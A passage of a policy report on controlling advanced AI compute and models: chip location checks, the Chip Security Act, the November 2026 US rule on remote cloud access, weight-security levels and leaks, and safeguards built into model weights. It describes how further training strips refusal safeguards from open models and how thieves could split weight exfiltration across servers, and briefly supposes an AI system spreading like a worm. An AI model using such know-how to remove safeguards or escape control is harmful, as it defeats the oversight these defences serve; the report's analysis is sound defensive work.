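The service covers more than 100,000 chips, which is under 2% of the six million that Nvidia expected to sell in 2025 alone. A smuggler can also choose not to install the agent. So the data can show that registered chips are genuine and roughly where they should be, but it provides no direct information about unregistered ones. It could still make missing chips much easier to notice. If Megaspeed had been required to register every chip it bought, Nvidia might have noticed the gap between Megaspeed's imports and the chips at its known sites much earlier.

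Some resellers seem willing to accept the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, said his company would gladly adopt it if that helped customers get approval to buy chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). His main worry was that other new US export rules might delay honest buyers in Malaysia.

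### Licences that run out

None of these checks can stop a smuggled chip from working. In Sastry and colleagues' terms, the buyer still has the power to exclude others. A renewable licence would return some of that power to a seller or a government.

One proposed control would require a chip to have a digitally signed permit to run at full speed. The permit would cover a fixed period or amount of computing, and the chip would measure how much of it remained. When it ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner loaded a new one. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss a version called offline licensing, in which the chip doesn't have to stay connected to the internet. The authority that issues the permits would see who asked for a renewal and for which chip, but not what the chip had computed. It would learn the chip's location only if renewal also required a location check.

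Suppose a chip would normally be useful for four years and each licence lasts 90 days. A smuggler who couldn't renew would get at most about 6% of the normal use and pay roughly 16 times as much per day of use. But a front company might keep renewing licences for chips it had secretly sent to China, so the authority would still need some information about where the chips are. Shorter licences would further limit how long smugglers could use the chips, but they would also make it more likely that an administrative mistake or a political dispute shuts down a lawful data centre.

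A chip could also limit how it works with other chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips that exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. The group could answer users' requests but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. Another proposal puts a secure processor next to each AI chip to enforce such rules, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of this design in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

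These controls are at very different stages.

| Stage in late 2026 | Controls |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Site inspections, Fleet Intelligence |
| Reportedly in use inside one company | Alphabet's location tracking for its own AI chips |
| Demonstrated | Independent signal-delay checks on Nvidia H100s |
| Proposed | A central chip registry, compulsory location checks, renewable licences, secure processors |

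Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two unnamed sources for the report about Alphabet. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions the H100 demonstrations. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the controls they discuss are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes.

### The Chip Security Act

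The Chip Security Act has become less strict since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. A version from August 2025 explicitly required a mechanism for location verification (House Rules Committee, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a more flexible version on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

The March version would require exported chips to have a mechanism for reliably checking whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips as options. These differ greatly in strength, and if Commerce accepted company statements alone, the law would add little to the declarations that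 smugglers already falsify.

Rehman compares the bill's deadlines with those of the original:

| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Duty to report possible diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
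| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive four years after the bill becomes law, if they arrive at all. The bill allows but doesn't require Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported chip. Rehman wants this registry to be compulsory. The reporting duty looks more useful than the slow timetable suggests, because it applies when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Companies would have to report a chip that didn't respond, after a reasonable time for repairs.

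The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July 2026 that senators planned to include it in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines and the AI Overwatch Act, another bill on China's access to AI chips. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate's was still stalled, according to MeriTalk. By mid-November the Chip Security Act was still under negotiation, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

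Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, co-sponsors the bill but wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. Newsroom America reports that he plans to introduce another bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip.

### Would it work, and would it be safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm his account. But Nvidia already offers a service that estimates location from signal delay, so the basic method seems feasible, though making it secure against people who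 want to cheat is harder.

Nvidia says publicly that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill of that name, replies that the bill's text explicitly rules out such features. This is a good answer for location checks, because a chip that can answer a timing message doesn't need to be able to receive a shutdown order.

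A renewable licence is very close to a kill switch, whatever the law calls it, because the chip stops working if the US government declines to renew. Even location checks add software and a valuable secret key, and a flaw in either could affect many customers at once. Publishing the source code, as Nvidia has done for its software agent, makes flaws easier to find but can't prove that there are none.

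Foreign buyers may also trust American chips less if the chips report to an American company. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in US technology. In return, better detection of smuggling could justify looser export rules and larger shipments to partner countries, according to the original text of US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rudometkin's reaction suggests that some buyers would accept this bargain. Governments that worry about losing access in a future dispute might not, especially if the bargain included licences.

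Chips already sold are another gap. Signal timing may help, since IAPS thinks software could provide it fairly cheaply without new hardware. But owners would have to install that software, and those with smuggled chips have no reason to. Today's chips will soon be a small part of the world's stock, so leaving them uncontrolled is acceptable if the policy aims to delay China, but not if it aims to prevent every dangerous training run.

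A determined state is the hardest opponent because it can keep chips offline and take them apart in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart believe that on-chip location checks would probably require better protection against tampering than chips have now. Defenders of the checks can reply that most smugglers want a profit. If every chip has its own key, extracting one key defeats the check on only that chip, and repeating the work thousands of times might cost more than the chips are worth. This reply is weaker if someone finds a flaw that all the chips share.

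Location checks also create work for BIS. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million exported chips, and a check flags all of them but also 2% of the rest. About two-thirds of the flagged chips would not have been diverted. The real burden would probably be lighter, because chips are housed in large groups and investigators could start with sites where hundreds fail the check at once.

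Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. The first point is largely irrelevant to export controls, which only need an occasional check that a chip is in a permitted country. The second is harder to answer, because a chip in a Singapore data centre would pass the location check whether it was serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

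## Cloud providers and rented computing power

A company that rents AI chips from a cloud provider uses them over a network, which is called remote access. Unlike a chip seller, the provider keeps the chips in its own building, so it can see which account is using which machines and can end the service within minutes.

Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. Providers are counting on that income to pay for the buildings, so they probably won't cancel the contracts unless the law requires it.

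### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers should take on four roles in governing AI: securing, record-keeping, verifying and enforcing. Governments already require similar work from other private companies. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks keep records that help investigators trace illegal money.

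Securing means protecting customers' models and data from theft, and data centres from attacks that could shut down important services. Customers want this anyway, so it is the easiest role to agree on.

As a record-keeper, the provider would note who used how much computing power and when. After an incident, investigators could then trace an AI system back to a person or company. A government could also use the records to see how computing power is distributed in its country, which it otherwise has to guess.

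Verifying goes further because the provider has to check whether a customer's claims are true. For example, if a developer told regulators that a training run was too small to need reporting, the provider could compare this claim with the computing time it had supplied. The provider would also check the customer's identity.

An enforcer limits or refuses service. Heim and colleagues give the examples of a developer without a required licence and an AI system that has started to spread like a computer worm. This role gives a government the most power but also does the most damage if the provider misjudges a customer.

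One difficulty is that the largest cloud companies also develop AI or are close partners of companies that do. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover a company's own use of its chips, so that it can't avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. Even then, a company such as Google would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge concerns about competition, but they expect little effect because the rules would cover only workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

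### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

Cloud providers collect a lot of information to bill customers and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to determine how much computing a customer has used and whether it was used to train a model or to run one.

| What the provider examines | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| Account and billing records | Who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long |
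| Basic data on how the hardware is used | Roughly how much computing was done, and probably whether it was training |
| The customer's code and data | What data went into the model, and whether the developer ran a particular safety test |

The amount of computing equals the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times their top speed, times the fraction of that speed they reached. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a customer runs 10,000 of them for 30 days at 40% of top speed, the total is about 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A provider with only the billing records wouldn't know the 40% figure, but it could still calculate a maximum of 2.6 × 10^25.

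Only the last row of the table requires access to confidential material. "Confidential computing" uses special hardware to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. Heim and colleagues hope it will eventually let customers prove the details in that row without revealing anything else, but this still needs research.

A customer can avoid much of this oversight by splitting its work among providers. If it rents 2,500 chips from each of four providers, each sees only a quarter of the total, and nobody adds up the total unless all four report to the same agency. Splitting a single training run this way is slow because the sites must keep exchanging updates over long distances. Answering users' requests is much easier to split, since each request can go to a different site.

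Identity checks have similar weaknesses. Tan points out that an anonymous shell company can hide the real owner, and a virtual private network can hide where a user is connecting from. A provider may see that a new company in Singapore is renting 5,000 chips and keeping them busy, yet know little about the company itself.

Microsoft's treatment of an Israeli military customer shows that a provider can learn how its services are used without reading the customer's data, but that cutting off service may achieve little. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, not the customer's data, and found support for parts of the report, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.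 On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of these services for a unit of the ministry. By then, according to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands and was planning to put them on Amazon's cloud. The cut-off ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, but the surveillance probably continued. Microsoft had held the relevant records all along and reviewed them only after the Guardian's report.

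### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Several large rentals by Chinese companies are public. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. A month later, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in other Southeast Asian data centres. All of this was legal under US law when Tan wrote in May 2026. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had also sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

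ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could remotely use the equivalent of about 1.03 million H100 chips, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. At the median estimate, they rent more than twice as much computing power as smugglers have brought into China, and slightly more than Chinese chipmakers have supplied.

The range is wide partly because the rental trade was legal and left only private contracts, not the indictments and customs records that smuggling leaves. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would answer. Even less is known about the neoclouds.

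ChinaTalk built its estimate from individual projects and gave each a range. The range for INF Tech is narrow because its chip count is public. The largest uncertainty is over a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, followed by projects for Tencent and Alibaba in the same region. For data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, the estimate relies on tender documents and press reports. ChinaTalk then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals, but there are no data to determine how large that multiplier should be.

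A separate estimate, based on how much computing power China's AI models would need, put China's total capacity at almost the same figure, about 2.8 million H100e. This makes the total more credible but is little help in working out how much of it is rented. If Chinese companies rented half as much as ChinaTalk estimates and smugglers brought in twice as much, the total would hardly change.

This capacity is probably useful for large training runs, although ChinaTalk also doubts this because of the delay on long-distance connections. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, so having engineers thousands of kilometres away hardly matters. The Alibaba and ByteDance cases suggest that training remotely works. One reader of the article pointed out that Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

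### The law before November 2026

BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that US export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An American company could therefore need a licence to sell a chip to a Chinese customer but not to rent that customer remote access to the same chip.

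The Biden administration first tried to identify the customers. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud providers verify who their foreign customers were and who owned or controlled them, known as know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Providers would also have told the government when a foreign customer trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted the rule to cover American customers working at the same scale too, since a dangerous model could just as easily come from one of them. The government never finished the rule.

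The Remote Access Security Act, a broader approach proposed in Congress, would redefine exports to include remote access, so that BIS could require licences for cloud services directly and punish providers that broke the rules. The House passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, and Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, described a bill on the subject as still pending in the Senate on 17 November 2026. The act wouldn't restrict anything until BIS wrote the regulations.

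The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put know-your-customer checks into its licences for chips sold to China. A January 2026 rule requires recipients to have rigorous procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). This relies on companies in China to turn away customers that the US government has blacklisted, and American officials can't easily check whether they do.

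Nvidia also acted before the government did. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China. A percentage is an odd way to limit computing power, because a provider could comply while earning 49% of its revenue from Chinese customers, and 49% of a large provider's chips may be far more than a small provider owns.

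On 12 November, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Chinese firms, including a major cloud company and several smaller laboratories, were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions would come sooner. Chinese buyers had similarly stockpiled memory chips in December 2024, importing millions of stacks before a deadline. Unlike chips already in China, which are out of Washington's reach, capacity reserved in Malaysia could still be lost if new restrictions stopped the provider from supplying it.

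### The rule of 19 November

BIS released its own rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public could comment. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone outside BIS.

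BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the main measure, an end-use control, which requires a licence based on what an item will be used for. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data centre can be in any country, and indirect access through a middleman also counts. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS decides on each application individually.

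The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for local customers and takes on a Chinese customer a year later. Morrison Foerster explains that the owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. A Malaysian company that lawfully bought its chips in 2025 may therefore need American permission to rent them out in 2027. The rule still applies if the chips are put into a foreign-made server.

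The licence requirement still applies to the chips, not to the rental service, so Wiley describes the rule as narrowing BIS's old position without fully reversing it. This matters because a sale between American companies inside the United States isn't an export. As Tan explains, BIS has few ways to restrict remote access to chips in American data centres. The new rule seems not to restrict such access, but the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS do so.

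"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The table compares this threshold with the two public deals, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of top speed.

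| Rented capacity | H100e | Multiple of the threshold | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold itself | 760 | 1 | About 13 months |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 5,750 | 7.6 | About 7 weeks |
| Tencent in Japan | 37,500 | 49 | About 8 days |

The threshold is low enough to cover any serious training run at a single site. Enforcing a threshold this low depends on the providers' own records, because 760 H100s draw only about one megawatt and nobody could identify them from outside. A company might try to stay below it by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. BIS partly anticipated this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers", sites networked to share work and data as a single whole. But ten unconnected providers would apparently not count as linked, even if one customer rented from all of them.

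The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" may be harder to police. These programs choose which products or videos to show someone, and BIS doesn't consider them a comparable threat. ByteDance needs them for TikTok, but it also trains language models, and it can run both kinds of model on the same chips. A provider would have to know which kind ByteDance was running, and that may require the access to code and data that customers are least willing to give.

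The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one after 17 February 2027 will "face future export restrictions". A separate provision gives some shipments that were already on their way 30 days to arrive. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) wrongly has the whole rule taking effect after 90 days, and Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) wrongly gives the 90 days to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

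That penalty works only if the owner needs new chips, so it seriously threatens a growing cloud company that wants every new generation of Nvidia chips but does little to deter a company content with the chips it has. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, so providers that relied on the old position may still be at legal risk. Morales reports that Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

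### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers will be. BIS says the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly.

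The exemption doesn't apply to the end-use control. Oracle, for instance, may not need a licence to bring chips into Malaysia, but it would still need one to provide ByteDance with significant computing power there. A Malaysian competitor would need a licence in both cases. The rule therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage in the region and moves business towards firms that US courts can reach.

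BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip limits against countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore replied that it was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore is reviewing the details with American officials.

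Another part of the rule tightens the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 by giving foundries fewer ways to show that a chip isn't restricted. The change applies when the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised, and the designer or its ultimate parent is in a place where AI chips require a licence. Those places now include the five new countries. Without this change, a company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia might set up a design firm there and order its own chips from Taiwan. An April rule from BIS (2026) gives designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status.

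The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights. It also describes the licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents as existing law, which should end the confusion that began when officials stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in 2025.

### Should rental have stayed open?

Supporters of the restrictions argue that it makes little sense to forbid a Chinese company to buy a chip and then let it use the same chip over the internet. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rental the "weakest link" in US export controls. Tan adds that restricting rentals would make American chips a better bargaining tool, since China has less reason to make concessions for chips that its companies can already use elsewhere.

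But rental also lets the United States monitor Chinese laboratories. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese laboratory that trains on those providers' machines may reveal how good its models are. This argument is sound for American providers, but Chinese companies seem to be aware of it. Tan thinks they probably prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can see less there. The benefit was largely theoretical for a neocloud in Johor that nobody had to report on. If the new rule pushes Chinese customers towards data centres in the United States, American officials may learn more, but the training would continue.

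AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 a chip. If the affected contracts were all for Chinese customers and had prices and lengths similar to Tencent's, they would cover about 157,000 B200s, or roughly 390,000 H100e, which is more than a third of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent. Those are big assumptions, and a delayed contract may still go ahead with a licence, but the rule has clearly had an effect before its first deadline.

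Tan's most interesting argument for waiting is that Washington could use this leverage only once. On this view, it was better to save the threat until Chinese AI became more dangerous, because using it early would give China a reason to build its own chips sooner. But BIS has kept some leverage by deciding on licences case by case, since it can approve more in return for a concession and refuse them later. The greater risk is retaliation. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. China still makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

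Foreign providers could also respond by buying Chinese chips. Tan thinks that having to vet customers might make these chips more attractive, though China currently has few to export. This shortage limits the danger in the short term, because a data centre in Thailand that gave up Nvidia chips would have few alternatives to buy in bulk.

Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 rented chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. That is true of today's best models, but the same chips could perform 10^25 operations in about seven weeks, and only a few dozen models had been trained with more than that by mid-2025. Tencent's 15,000 are a more serious concern. ChinaTalk's median implies that rentals make up over a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies, so for a government that wants to delay China, leaving rentals unrestricted would have undone much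 of the effect of its other controls.

The rule won't remove that whole third, because BIS will grant some licences, recommender systems are exempt, and small sites fall below the threshold. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models in China and run them abroad. This fits the threshold, since laboratories can spread users' requests over many small data centres but can't easily split a training run that way. Some demand will probably also go to smugglers, as seems to have happened after the H20 restriction in 2025.

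Like other export controls, the rule does very little to prevent ordinary misuse, which usually takes far fewer than 760 H100s. Identity checks on every small customer would find more fraudsters and hackers, but at a much higher cost for each one.

Even if a provider cuts off the right customer immediately, it can't take back what the customer has already computed, because the customer can download a trained model long before the account closes. Any model that a Chinese laboratory finishes in Malaysia before 17 February will still work after that date.

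## Model weights: secured, stolen or published

A model's weights are numbers, called parameters, stored in one or more ordinary computer files. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A fast office connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy it in under 15 minutes. By contrast, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation.

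Running the model still takes hardware, mainly because the chips need enough memory to hold the weights. Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs at least 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or in practice two eight-chip servers. Storing each parameter in half a byte would fit it on one server, but usually makes the model slightly worse. The US rule on rented chips starts at about 760 H100s, nearly 50 times as many as in two servers. A thief also needs to know how the model's parts fit together, but RAND thinks someone could perhaps work this out from the weights.

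### Keeping the file secure

A developer that holds the only copies of a model's weights can decide who uses the model and how, unless someone steals them. RAND interviewed 32 experts on security and AI and set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of its requirements | Independent layers of security |
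|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | More than a password to log in | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
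| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for models serving customers | 8 |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, gives developers a more detailed target.

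Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the file is so large. A server limited to one megabit a second could send about 20 answers of a thousand words each every second, but it would need about three months to send a terabyte. A thief who controlled 100 servers could take a different part of the file from each and finish in less than a day, and compressing the file would shorten the time further. Some of RAND's experts considered the limit extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought it was neither.

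According to *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, developers don't publish the security level they meet. The best recent public judgement is in an outside analyst's 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, with some SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run on some systems and limits outgoing data, though it enforces the limit on the network and not in hardware. But the FAR.AI talk mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines and laptops, which would fail SL2.

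Several lapses at Anthropic in 2026 also suggest that SL3 may be too high a rating. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on the day Anthropic began a limited release. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed information about the model and the source code of its programming tool. None of these incidents was a reported theft of weights, but the first was a failure to control access, which is a large part of SL3's purpose.

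*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should first strengthen security around the models they use internally. These models may be more capable than anything on sale, and some are test versions that researchers use without safeguards. They are also easier to isolate, because they don't have to serve millions of customers over the internet.

### After a theft

Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never discover the theft, as SecurityWeek notes. According to RAND, skilled state hackers typically stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of known thefts by states is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

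RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both cases fit the earlier calculation that the chance of a leak rises quickly as more parties hold the weights.

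After a theft, how much control remains depends on what the thief does with the weights. A criminal who posts them online has in effect published them. A state will probably keep them secret, since sharing them would give away its advantage. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a model from spreading further while only a limited group has it, though they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

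Chip controls also still work against a state that steals a model. The state can easily run a few copies, but serving a whole economy or army takes far more hardware. It also can't learn from the weights how to build a better model. For that it needs the developer's methods, which are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Losing the methods may be worse than losing one model if the aim is to delay a rival, because the methods improve every later model, but losing the weights is worse if the aim is to prevent misuse.

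### What remains after publication

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can delete its own copy but not the copies that others have downloaded. If 1,000 people have downloaded the file and each independently has a 1% chance of reposting it, at least one almost certainly will.

A developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses. This works fairly well against a large company with lawyers and a reputation, but it does nothing to stop an anonymous fraudster. Many developers set no such limits. Epoch AI lists three leading Chinese models, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, as open for unrestricted use. Google's Gemma 4 comes with restrictions.

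Sites that host models can also remove them. Meta sent takedown requests after the LLaMA leak, but the file was already circulating on peer-to-peer networks, where users download from one another and no company is in charge. Taking a model down still makes it harder to find, which probably puts off casual users. Removal may be more useful against modified versions that few people have downloaded yet.

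The need for hardware limits misuse for only a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. Someone who can't get two servers today may therefore need only a gaming computer next year for the same performance. Renting is also cheap. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on long simulated cyberattacks, it estimated that a full run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's closed Opus models.

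A developer that publishes a model's weights also can no longer monitor use, ban a user, improve the safeguards on copies that others hold or withdraw the model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Platform controls can still work after a model is trained further, as *Beyond Training* notes, but only if the user goes through a platform.

### Safeguards inside the weights

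Safeguards built into the weights would avoid much of this problem. Most developers train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but this training mostly hides an ability without removing it. When AISI tested recent open-weight models, the models refused only occasionally, and the refusals hardly hindered the tests.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing when it deals with a harmful topic. Another, tamper-resistant training, prepares the model for later attempts to change it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that further training consistently undoes the existing methods within several hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. They did not test one well-known version of tamper-resistant training because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier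 studies had found that it also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by removing related material from the training text. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some on unfiltered text and others on the filtered text.

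The filter worked in two stages:

1. A simple program searched every document for words from a list of suspicious terms. Over 90% of documents contained too few to matter and passed.
2. A small language model read the rest and judged whether they really contained unwanted knowledge.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training documents. In the final phase of training, the second stage cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%, because the word search had flagged a lot of harmless biology.

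The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is not itself dangerous but that people tend to learn alongside dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the older safeguards could withstand.

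This is a real improvement, but the attack used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, and a state or a rich criminal group could use far more. The models were also far smaller than today's best, which may be better at inferring what the filter removed.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods complement each other. But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

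Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking. A model can be a good programming assistant without knowing much about dangerous viruses, but finding a flaw in software uses much the same skills as fixing one. The developer also has to decide to filter before training starts, because it can't remove text from a model that has already learned from it. Filtering is therefore a good safeguard only if the developer is careful enough to use it.

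### How far behind are open models?

Nobody can recall a published model, and this matters more because the best ones are only months behind closed models. The newest measurement of the gap, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

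On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so any single figure depends partly on when it is measured.

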